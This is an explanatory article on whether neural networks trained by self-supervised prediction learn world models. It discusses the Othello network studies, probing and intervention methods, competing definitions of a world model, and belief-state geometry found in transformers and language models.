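# World Models Learned Without Supervision, and Whether Capable Agents Have a Single Unified One

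## What the assumption says and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal representation of the state of its environment, of how that state changes, or of both. Engineers can write one by hand, as when they program a chess engine to store the board in memory. Networks that learn to predict text, video or the results of actions also seem to acquire world models, without anyone writing the models or labelling the data. People reasoning about advanced AI often assume that any capable system will have a world model, and that it will be more or less a single model rather than a patchwork.

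In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Players turn over any line of enemy discs they trap between two of their own, and every legal move must turn over at least one disc. The records listed only the squares where discs were placed, in order. The network received each square as one of 60 arbitrary symbols (the four central squares start full). This input did not show that C4 lies below B4, and it included neither the rules nor the discs' colours. The network was trained only to predict the next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training.

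To judge whether a move is legal, a person needs to know where the discs are and what colour each one is at that moment, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. Saying that the network knows the board could mean any of three things. Its moves may only look like those of something that knows the board. Part of its internal activity may represent the board, with its predictions depending on that part. Or it may have a single representation of the board that every prediction depends on. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence that the network's moves look right is not yet evidence that they all depend on a single representation.

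### How a network learns to predict

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes its output to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the numbers passed between layers change with every input. These changing numbers are the network's internal activity, or activations. The Othello network was a small GPT, the kind of network behind chatbots, with eight layers. At each layer, it kept a list of 512 numbers for each move in the record, and the list for a move could draw on information from earlier moves. It used the last layer's list for the most recent move to compute a probability for each of the 60 squares.

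The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For every move in every record, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the move that in fact came next, and computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log p(actual next move)

If the network gave the actual move a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave it 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Calculus then shows, for each weight, which way a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves all the weights a little in that direction. This is gradient descent:

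new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The training procedure includes no representation of the board. But the games consisted of random legal moves, so the best a predictor can do is divide its probability among the legal moves and give the illegal ones none. Any change to the weights that helps separate legal moves from illegal ones lowers the loss, so gradient descent will push the network towards tracking the discs if that helps. A collection of heuristics, each good in a limited range of cases, would also lower the loss, so the low error rate alone does not show what the network learned.

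Language models learn in the same way from text, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of squares. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the identity on which this next-token prediction rests. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of one-step predictions:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

A network that got every one-step prediction right would therefore also get the probability of every possible text right. If the text describes events and their consequences, the predictions have to reflect both.

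This kind of training is self-supervised. In supervised learning, people label the data with the right answers, for instance by marking photographs that contain a cat. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data, because the training program hides one part and scores the network on predicting it from the rest. "Unsupervised" is the older and broader term for learning from unlabelled data, and it also covers methods that only sort items into groups. For modern networks, "self-supervised" and "unsupervised" mostly describe the same practice.

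### States, policies and agents

The Othello board is a latent state, a fact about the world that the network never observes and could only infer from its observations. In the general case Zhu describes, the world is in a state *sₜ* at each moment *t*, and an agent (anything that acts in the world, such as a robot or a piece of software) receives an observation *oₜ* that may reveal only part of that state. The agent then takes an action *aₜ*, and the world passes to a new state with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent has access only to its history *hₜ*, the observations and actions so far.

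In Othello, the history determines the state, since anyone who knows the rules and the list of moves can reconstruct the board. In most worlds, the history leaves some of the state uncertain. A robot whose microphone picks up a cup falling in the next room can at best assign probabilities to where the cup might be now. The probability distribution over all possible states given the history, p(sₜ | hₜ), is called the belief state.

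A policy is the rule by which an agent turns its history and its goal into an action. Many agents learn their policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for success. Some designs are model-based, meaning they include a component that predicts what would follow from each possible action and use it to compare actions before taking one. Others are model-free, meaning they have no component built to predict the environment and instead adjust the policy, or estimates of expected reward, directly from experience.

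"Model-free" describes only how engineers built the agent. Zhu thinks that even a policy learned this way may need to capture parts of the environment implicitly to choose well. If so, a model-free agent could have a world model somewhere in its weights and activations even though its designers didn't put it there. The Othello network is a still more modest case, because it has no goal and its training favours legal moves over illegal ones but not good moves over bad ones.

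### Reading the inside and changing it

People can't tell whether 512 activations encode a board just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small separate function that takes the network's activations as input and outputs a fact about the world, such as whether a given square is empty, black or white. The correct answers are easy to get here because an ordinary program can replay the game. The researchers fit the probe on some positions and test it on others.

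An accurate probe could still mislead, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves, which a flexible probe can use. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained network and compared the results. A deeper problem is that a probe establishes only a correlation, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The board could be readable from the activations without affecting which move the network chooses.

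Interventions test whether the network uses the representation. Researchers change the activations, for instance so that the probe reads one white disc as black, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the representation, its predictions should shift to the moves that are legal on the altered board; otherwise, they should stay the same. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both reported that the predictions shifted in the Othello network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) have since reported, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, that seven language models trained on the game all learned the layout of the board.

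### An old idea and an overloaded term

The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he suggested that an organism carrying in its head a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and prepare for situations before they arose. By a model he meant any physical system whose parts relate to one another as the parts of the real process do. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but calculates the height of the tide by adding up oscillations. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's return in machine learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who added to a control system a module, the "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. It then follows the term to his 2018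 work with David Ha, in which an agent could train entirely inside a simulation that a network had learned without labels.

By 2026 the term covered much more. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, called it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today" in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). She complained that a video model that draws beautiful but physically impossible flames goes by the same name as a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. In June 2026 the news agency AP quoted both her and Yann LeCun, who had left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a world-model company, and who said on a podcast that the phrase "is quickly becoming a buzzword". LeCun himself defines a world model fairly narrowly, as one that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. At the other extreme, Zhu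 notes that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. On that reading, hardly any successful agent would lack one.

### Four claims

The loose vocabulary hides the fact that the assumption has several parts, and some plans for making AI safe lean on more than one of them. Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), proposes in his 2025 *Research Agenda* to obtain a powerful, well-structured world model by compressing a large and varied body of data, and to use the knowledge in it without building an agent at all. Such a plan needs the data to be enough to produce the model, and it needs the model to hang together. Written out separately, the assumption comes to this:

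1. **A capable agent's behaviour carries accurate information about its world.** Someone who could watch the agent's choices in enough situations could work out from them how its world is, or how it changes. Zhu asserts a cautious version, that effective decisions often require an agent to capture the relevant aspects of its environment implicitly. Li and colleagues cite Emily Bender, Luciano Floridi and their co-authors for the contrary worry, that language models may rely on spurious correlations, which can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

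2. **That information is represented inside the agent, and the agent uses it.** Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues assert this of the Othello network, on the strength of their interventions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks denied in 1991 that intelligence needs representation at all.

3. **The representations form largely one model.** Different tasks draw on the same representation of a thing, a change to one fact reaches whatever depends on it, and the agent's predictions could all be true of one possible world. Ruthenis expects something close to this in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, where he argues that world models will tend to become a separate module with consistently formatted parts. Nanda and colleagues give a reason for doubt: late in the game their network often arrives at the legal moves before it has worked out the board, and they suspect that it contains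 more than one circuit for the job.

4. **Prediction without labels is enough to build such a model.** Ruthenis relies on a strong form of this, and Zhu on a weak one, since he thinks next-token prediction may produce implicit representations of the world but does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions. Zidan and colleagues doubt it for language models, which in their view lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and any lasting representation of its state, and the roboticist Martin Hebert told AP that picking up a cup is far more complex than predicting the next word.

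Some of the doubts about prediction are specifically about text. Zidan and colleagues object to text as the training material, but in the same survey they credit large-scale self-supervised training with producing usable simulators for robots. Hebert similarly objects that words leave out the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand, and the contact with the cup. Li and colleagues cite philosophical work by Bender and Alexander Koller and mathematical work by William Merrill and others for a broader objection, that training on sequences is inherently limited.

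An agent could satisfy some of the four claims and fail others. An ordinary Othello program keeps one board in memory and consults it for every move, so it has a single model that it uses, but a programmer supplied that model and the program did not learn it through prediction. A table that paired every possible record of play with its legal continuations would behave perfectly, even though no entry in it would represent a disc. (Othello has far too many possible games for anyone to build this table, but a large enough collection of narrow rules might come close to it.) A network might also use a representation of the board in the opening and a shortcut near the end, when few squares are empty, so that only some of its predictions depend on the board. The answer can also differ between worlds. Lists of moves may be enough to recover a board of 64 squares, while no amount of text is enough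 to recover what an agent needs to know to handle a cup.

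## What counts as a world model

Testing the four claims requires first deciding what counts as a world model. Zidan and colleagues found no definition that everyone accepts, but most uses of the term rely on a state, transition or behavioural definition.

Under the state definition, a system has a world model if its internal activity represents how the world is now. For example, researchers found that the Othello network's internal activity represents the current board position.

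By the transition definition, a world model predicts how the world will change. *From Tokens to States* (2026) writes it as four items, (S, A, T, ρ₀). S is the set of possible states, A the set of possible actions, and ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. T is the transition function, which supplies the probabilities p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) from the previous section. An agent can plan by applying T repeatedly to predict where a course of action would lead before taking it. Zidan and colleagues note that the term keeps this fairly precise meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where a component that predicts rewards usually accompanies the transition function. Jonathan Richens and colleagues also use a transition function in their proof that sufficiently capable agents must have a world model.

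The behavioural definition depends only on a system's outputs. A system has a world model in this sense if, after every history, it produces only continuations that the true rules of the domain allow, such as legal moves in a game or possible turns in a street network. Where chance plays a part, its outputs must match the true probabilities. Keyon Vafa and colleagues have built tests of this kind for domains whose rules form a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

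The same network can meet one definition of a world model but not another. A generator that predicts the next video frame from the previous frame and a player's button presses meets the transition definition, if video frames count as states. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that such a network doesn't necessarily contain a world model in their sense, which is a version of the state definition.

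### Maps, orreries and simulators

Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, thinks being a model is a matter of degree. In a lecture, *Language Models as World Models* (2024), he used models of the solar system as an example, ranking them by the questions people can answer with them.

A map of the planets shows their sizes and their distances from the Sun. A reader can use it to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury, but not to find where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank that moves the planets, can show their future positions and the next eclipse. However, its gears fix the orbits, so someone who wanted to know what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places would have to take it apart and work out new gears. A full gravitational simulation could also show the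 effects of the swap, but it would need much more computation and setup work.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell ranks a lookup table of memorised answers below a map and doubts that the table should be called a model.

The scale loosely fits the definitions. A map represents a state, while an orrery predicts transitions as long as nobody interferes with the system. Only the simulator would give a good transition function for every action an agent might take, including untried ones. Andreas places language models between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and thinks they may rank higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

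Mitchell adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that nobody understands well what does the reading inside a brain or a machine. This is a problem for the state definition, because a researcher may be able to read a map in a network that never uses it.

### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set out to make the state definition precise enough to test. They deliberately leave out the effects of actions. Their example is a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner, and it has these parts:

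```
X (camera image) --f₁--> Z (activations) --f₂--> Y (motor signals)
^                        |                       |
α                        g                       h
|                        v                       v
W (living room) ---φ₁--> M (floor plan) ---φ₂--> A (movement)
```

The world W is the real living room with everything in it. The observation function α is the camera, which turns the room into an image X. The network is a function f from images to motor signals Y, and the definition splits it into two stages at some layer. The first stage, f₁, turns the image into the activations Z at that layer, and f₂ turns those activations into motor signals. The definition doesn't require a mathematical description of the living room or the camera, which nobody could write.

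M is the proposed world model, here the robot's position on a floor plan. Two functions lead to it. The modelling function φ₁ goes directly from the room to the floor plan, as a person with a tape measure would. The reading function g goes from the network's activations to the floor plan, and it is what the previous section called a probe. The activations contain the model if

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

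The left-hand square of the diagram commutes when both routes from W to M give the same answer. Suppose the robot is one metre from the west wall and three metres from the south wall. The modelling function gives the point (1, 3) and ignores the colour of the sofa. On the other route, the camera takes an image, the first stage of the network turns it into activations, and g computes two numbers from them. If those numbers are also 1 and 3, and the two routes agree wherever the robot goes, the activations contain the floor plan. In practice, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate agreement. They add that a loose fit would allow for a network that combines a world model with assorted heuristics, and they suspect that many networks do this.

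#### Why the reading function must be simple

Without further limits, every network would meet the definition, because one could apply any function g to the activations and call the result the model. The definition therefore allows only simple functions for both φ₁ and g. A simple φ₁ is usually one that a person can understand and describe. A simple g might be a linear function (a weighted sum of the activations), the value of a single neuron, or a very small network.

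A complicated g could also perform the computation that the researchers want to attribute to the network. Suppose the first stage of the vacuum cleaner's network only scrambled the pixels. If g were a large enough network, it could learn to unscramble them and calculate the robot's position, but its success would show only that the scrambled pixels still contained that information. Andreas gives the same reason for using a single matrix, rather than a deep network, to read the state of a story from a language model's activations. He says a deep network might itself have learned to interpret the text.

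*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", distinguishes information that is merely present from information in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear function can't read it, so the brain has to process the signals further. A linear format is usable partly because the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can extract the information in one step.

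The restriction does have a drawback. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a representation can carry information about a state even when no reading function recovers that state to a given accuracy. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, especially if the researchers tried only linear probes.

#### What "learned" and "emergent" add

The floor plan might have been easy to read from the network's input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model learned only if no function as simple as the one that reads it from the activations could read it from the input. Suppose the camera hangs from the ceiling and the robot is a dark disc on a white floor. A weighted sum of the pixels then gives the robot's position, with each pixel weighted by its coordinates. If the camera were mounted on the robot, the position would be much harder to get from the raw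 pixels, and finding it in the activations would be evidence about what the network computes.

A network's input often contains more information than it seems to. Around 1980, the mathematician Floris Takens published a result about systems whose state takes n numbers to describe. Under mild conditions, an observer who records only one number at each moment can reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system from 2n + 1 successive readings. A network trained to predict the next reading could therefore appear to have discovered the hidden state when any long enough stretch of its input already contained it. Comparing simple functions applied to the input and to the activations isn't quite fair when the two differ greatly in size, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest passing the input through a random function as a control. The untrained Othello network served a similar purpose.

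A model is emergent, in their sense, if no simple function can read it from the output Y either. If engineers had trained the vacuum cleaner to report its coordinates, it would be unsurprising to find coordinates inside it. This sense is unrelated to the common use of "emergent" in machine learning for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

#### What "causal" adds

The right-hand side of the diagram connects the floor plan to the robot's movements. In the strong version, M is causally complete, meaning that some function φ₂ maps the model to the output so that φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z) for the activations z. The position on the floor plan would then determine every motor signal. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this may be possible for small artificial tasks such as modular addition (adding as on a clock face), but they doubt that anyone will find a complete model inside ChatGPT.

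The weaker version covers only some aspect A of the output, which a function h picks out:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect must vary from one input to another, since otherwise any model would predict it perfectly.

A real example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network they had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. W is the world in which people wrote the reviews, including their feelings, and X is the text. M is the writer's sentiment, and φ₁ is the judgement of a human reader. The reading function g is about as simple as possible, because it takes the value of one neuron. That value was a state-of-the-art predictor of sentiment.

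Radford and colleagues then fixed the neuron's value while the network wrote. At zero the network wrote negative text, and at one it wrote positive text. A is therefore the sentiment of the output, as human readers judge it. The model is causal but far from complete, since knowing that a reviewer is happy doesn't tell anyone which letter comes next. (A later paper by Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest questioned the neuron's role in prediction. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider its results unclear.)

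A world model is local if the diagram commutes only in some part of the world, W′. Belinda Li and colleagues found that a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain represented the state of that domain, but there is no evidence that this representation explains what the model does with other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

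### Hard cases

Tic-tac-toe has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, so a program could play it from a table that stores the best reply to each one. This table has a perfect model of the game under the behavioural definition but none under the state definition, because looking up a sequence yields only an entry number, and if the numbering is arbitrary, no simple function of that number gives the board. If the entries also listed the next board for each move, the table would meet the transition definition too, and an agent could plan with it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg still think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. They care about how a system works because they want to know whether its performance could extend to new conditions, and the table would not work on a larger board.

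A defender of the behavioural definition could answer that such a table is already infeasible for Othello, so a system that behaves well across enough of a realistic world probably has something better than a table. That seems right, but it treats behaviour as evidence of a world model, and the model itself is still something inside the system that needs explaining.

The case also shows that "linear" doesn't always mean "simple". If the table marked its current entry with a one in a list of almost a million zeros, a linear function could recover the board by storing a separate answer for each entry. That function would be a second lookup table, and it would fail on any entry left out when the researchers fitted it. The board is also easy to compute from the input, because marks in tic-tac-toe never move or change, so adding up each player's moves gives the position. Finding the board in a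 network that reads the list of moves therefore wouldn't show that the network had learned a model of it. Othello is a better test because discs change colour during play.

Researchers have long known that simple statistics about which words occur near one another contain rough information about where places are. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much. He used static word embeddings, which give every word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it, and averaged the lists for the words in each place name. No network processed the names. The almost 40,000 places came from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had earlier read coordinates from the activations of language models.

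A linear function of the embeddings explained between 50% and 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude for places left out of the fitting. Using activations from Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model, raised this to about 87%. Much of that lead came from putting places in the right country, since giving every place the average position of its true country would explain 96%. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of embeddings. Some of the clues were plainly not maps, since the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and those of western places were closer to American universities. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the fitting, every method did worse than guessing the average location of the missing places.

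Why should counts of words contain a map at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two place names appear together, allowing for how common each one is, depends only on the distance between the places:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

Karkada and colleagues prove that in embeddings trained on such text, each main direction of variation follows a wave across the underlying space, and that a linear function can combine these waves to recover coordinates. By the same argument, the months form a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because the season affects many other words too.

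On this account, where things are affects what people write about them, so word associations can also be a rough map. By the state definition, the counts contain a model. But if a network took those counts as input, the geography in its activations would not qualify as learned. Language models receive text in order rather than tables of counts, so their case is less clear, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that they lack internal models. His comparison shows that accurate decoding can't settle whether they have them, and it doesn't cover interventions.

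In a mechanical thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and opens or closes a switch. The bend contains a model of the room's temperature that a linear function can read, and the bend completely determines the output. So the thermostat has a causally complete world model, though a tiny one. The model isn't learned, because the temperature is already the input. The thermostat predicts nothing, and an observer can infer from its behaviour only whether the room is above or below one temperature. People who find it silly to credit a thermostat with a world model probably either require something like the "learned" condition or expect a model to cover much more of the world.

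A network could contain a world model that it doesn't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a perfect model of the world, but the rest of the network uses only Z₂. A probe would find the model, but deleting it wouldn't change the network's behaviour. Something similar happens in real networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues on language networks that encode grammatical and other linguistic properties their task doesn't require. It also cites Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the network's behaviour.

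*From Tokens to States* shows that every ordinary language model fits the transition definition if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The transition function is then never wrong, because it only adds the token to the text. The paper presents this as a reason to treat language models as a special case of world models. It also means that the transition definition is very easy to satisfy unless the states must be those of a world outside the text.

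| Case | Can a simple function read the state? | Does it predict transitions? | Does its behaviour fit the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe table | No, if the numbering is arbitrary | Only if it also stores the next boards | Yes, perfectly |
| Word counts | Roughly, but the map comes with the data | No | Nothing to test until something uses the counts |
| Thermostat | Yes, but the input already gives it | No | Only around one temperature |
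| Network that ignores its map | Yes, with no effect on the output | Not by means of the map | Depends on the rest of the network |
| Text generator, with text as its world | Yes, since the state is the input | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |

### Containing, using and being organised around a model

The network that does not use its map still contains a world model. Baker and colleagues find the same distinction between containing a model and using it across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Some researchers call any internal state that carries information a representation, others require the information to be in a usable format, and others require that the system use it.

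Whether a system uses a representation depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, which require that a pattern of activations carry information about something and that the system use this information to perform a particular task. The vacuum cleaner might use its floor plan to steer but not to decide whether to recharge.

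A system is organised around a world model only if it uses that same model for most of what it does. None of the three definitions requires this.

That limits which of the four claims each definition can test. The behavioural definition can test the claim that a capable agent's choices carry accurate information about its world, and so can the transition definition if researchers can infer T from those choices. To test the claim that the information is represented and used, researchers need to examine the network's internals, using a reading function to show that the network contains a model and interventions to show that it uses one. They could look for either a state or a transition function this way. The "learned" and "emergent" conditions help test the claim that prediction without labels is enough, because they exclude models that were already in the data or that the training task required.

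Showing that the representations form largely one model is harder. The behavioural definition can test part of this claim, since predictions that fit the true rules everywhere can all be true of one world. But even a causally complete model could be a patchwork, because M can be any list of numbers. The vacuum cleaner might have one floor plan for the kitchen and another for the hall, with the doorway between them in a slightly different place on each. Its movements could depend only on these two plans, and a probe could read both. To detect the patchwork, a researcher would have to move the doorway on one plan and check whether the robot's route through the other room changed.

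## How predicting text produces a model of what lies behind it

The argument that prediction is enough to build a world model starts from the loss. On a text of N tokens, a network with weights θ has an average loss of

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Over many texts, this average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(next token | history) + average KL(p ‖ p_θ)

The first part of the loss, the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, so no network can reduce it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Training therefore pushes the network towards the true probabilities of the next token given the history. If something hidden affects the text, those probabilities depend on what the history reveals about it.

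Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B, and is equally likely to start in either. At each step it emits "x" or "y", then keeps its state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It emits "x" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. A predictor that ignores the history does best by giving "x" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 at every step.

Now suppose the first symbol is "x". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the source was in A:

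P(A | x) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

The source may have switched since then, so the belief in A for the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682. The probability that the next symbol is "x" is then 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 ≈ 0.641. If the first symbol had been "y", that probability would be 0.439. Using these two probabilities instead of 0.55 lowers the average loss on the second symbol from 0.688 to 0.668.

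The latest symbol alone isn't enough either, since the probability of another "x" is 0.690 after "xx" but 0.553 after "yx". A predictor still doesn't have to store the whole sequence. It can keep only its current belief in A, a single number that contains everything in the history relevant to predicting the future, and update it after each symbol.

A source of this kind is called a hidden Markov model. With more states, the belief becomes a list of probabilities η, one for each state, and the update is

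η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and multiplying by **1** adds up the results. In the example, the rows of T⁽ˣ⁾ are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by T⁽ˣ⁾ gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318), as before. The predictor has to learn the rules of the source and also work out, for each new text, which state the source is in.

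### Belief states inside a transformer

An ideal predictor can compute its probabilities this way, but a trained network might do something else. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) worked out what the beliefs should look like and then searched for them in a transformer, the type of network behind GPT. Their main test used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state and the centre for equal probability for all three. Each history leads to one point, and because the same update rules apply repeatedly, these points together form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

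Shai and colleagues trained the network only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear function from the last layer's 64 activations for each symbol to the three probabilities in the belief. The result closely resembled the predicted fractal. It appeared gradually during training and held up when they fitted the function on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the fit put every point near the centre of the triangle, so a linear function can't draw this fractal from just any set of activations.

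These worlds were very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network reaches its beliefs by Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) suggests that the network might reach them by using attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, to move information within the space of beliefs. It also reports that the geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and pass a fixed-size list of activations forward.

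The model a network learns may differ from the mechanism that produced the data. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so prediction alone can't distinguish them. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest one. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), networks represented beliefs about compact models from the mathematics of quantum theory, in cases where no finite classical model could generate the data. The "world" that a predictor learns is therefore a compact description of what affects its data, and its parts may or may not correspond to parts of the real source.

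### Facts that do not affect the next token

The loss at each position depends only on the next token, so training might seem to reward only information that helps predict that token. The Mess3 result can't rule this out. In Mess3, as in the example with A and B, beliefs and next-token probabilities carry the same information, so a probe that finds one will find the other. In the example, the probability of "x" is always 0.3 plus half the belief in A.

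Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts partway through and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether a 0 or a 1 is due. Both should give even odds for the next symbol. But the first observer knows that a 0 will follow the random bit, while the second knows that a 1 will follow if the next symbol is 0. A predictor that treated the two histories alike could still do fine on the next symbol, but it would predict the one after it badly.

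In general, any difference in the distant future eventually becomes a difference in the next token. A network that minimises its loss at every position must therefore be able to recover that difference when it affects the next token. Shai and colleagues cite a proof of this for recurrent networks, but offer the claim only as a hypothesis for transformers. A transformer can look back at the text, so it could in principle drop a distinction and work it out again later.

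Shai and colleagues tested this with a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about the source's hidden state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances in the network's representation matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token probabilities. The network had therefore kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. The whole pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all the layers. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so good prediction doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

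A weaker version of the objection still holds. Failing to learn a fact that changes one token in ten million adds almost nothing to the loss, and failing to learn one that never affects any text adds nothing. A network can also predict well by learning separate rules for histories that lead to the same state, instead of treating them alike. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a network can predict the next step of taxi routes almost perfectly without having a coherent street map. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) later took up this problem in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*.

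Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to predict each move of routes through networks of 100 places, given a start and a goal. The transformers reached about 97% accuracy. Two routes that pass through the same place on the way to the same goal continue in much the same way, but on the street networks the average similarity between their activations was only 0.22, compared with 0.03 for unrelated routes and 1 for activations that point in the same direction. The activations may still have encoded the place and the goal, alongside a lot of detail about how the route began.

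One way to strengthen the incentive is to have the network predict several tokens ahead at every position:

L_MTP = average of −Σₖ log p_θ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ), for k = 1 to K

After training, the network still writes one token at a time. With K = 4, the similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.32. But Zhong and colleagues showed that the new objective can also strengthen illegal moves. In a world with two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, training on two-step predictions strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. They call such shortcuts "structural hallucinations".

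To fix this, they add two penalties. The first pulls the network's forecast of its own later activations towards its actual later activations, and the second pulls the forecast towards the representation of the token that actually appears. The similarity rose to 0.38, and they report that the network also produced more legal routes. The first penalty only makes the network consistent with itself, so any new information about the streets still has to come from the tokens.

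### From artificial sources to language models

Each of these networks was trained on a single artificial source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six publicly available language models 20,000-token strings of two or three different letters, generated by hidden Markov models. They used 40 sources and designed 30 of them for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. Each language model had to work out the source's rules from the string while also tracking the source's state.

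In the last quarter of each string, a linear function could read the correct beliefs from the activations, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. For two of the four families of sources, the activations gave the beliefs more accurately than the true next-token probabilities did. Balcells and colleagues also changed the part of the activations that encoded the belief over the last ten tokens. The models' predictions moved towards those that fitted the new belief, but inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect.

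Some of this fit has a simpler explanation, because beliefs could also be read fairly accurately from the activations when the string had almost no structure beyond neighbouring letters. The model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely typically predicted only about as well as an ideal predictor that sees the last four or so letters, although its activations seemed to contain more information than its output used. The sources were also ones that the models could already predict well. Changing a belief also changes the next-token probabilities, so Balcells and colleagues couldn't determine whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

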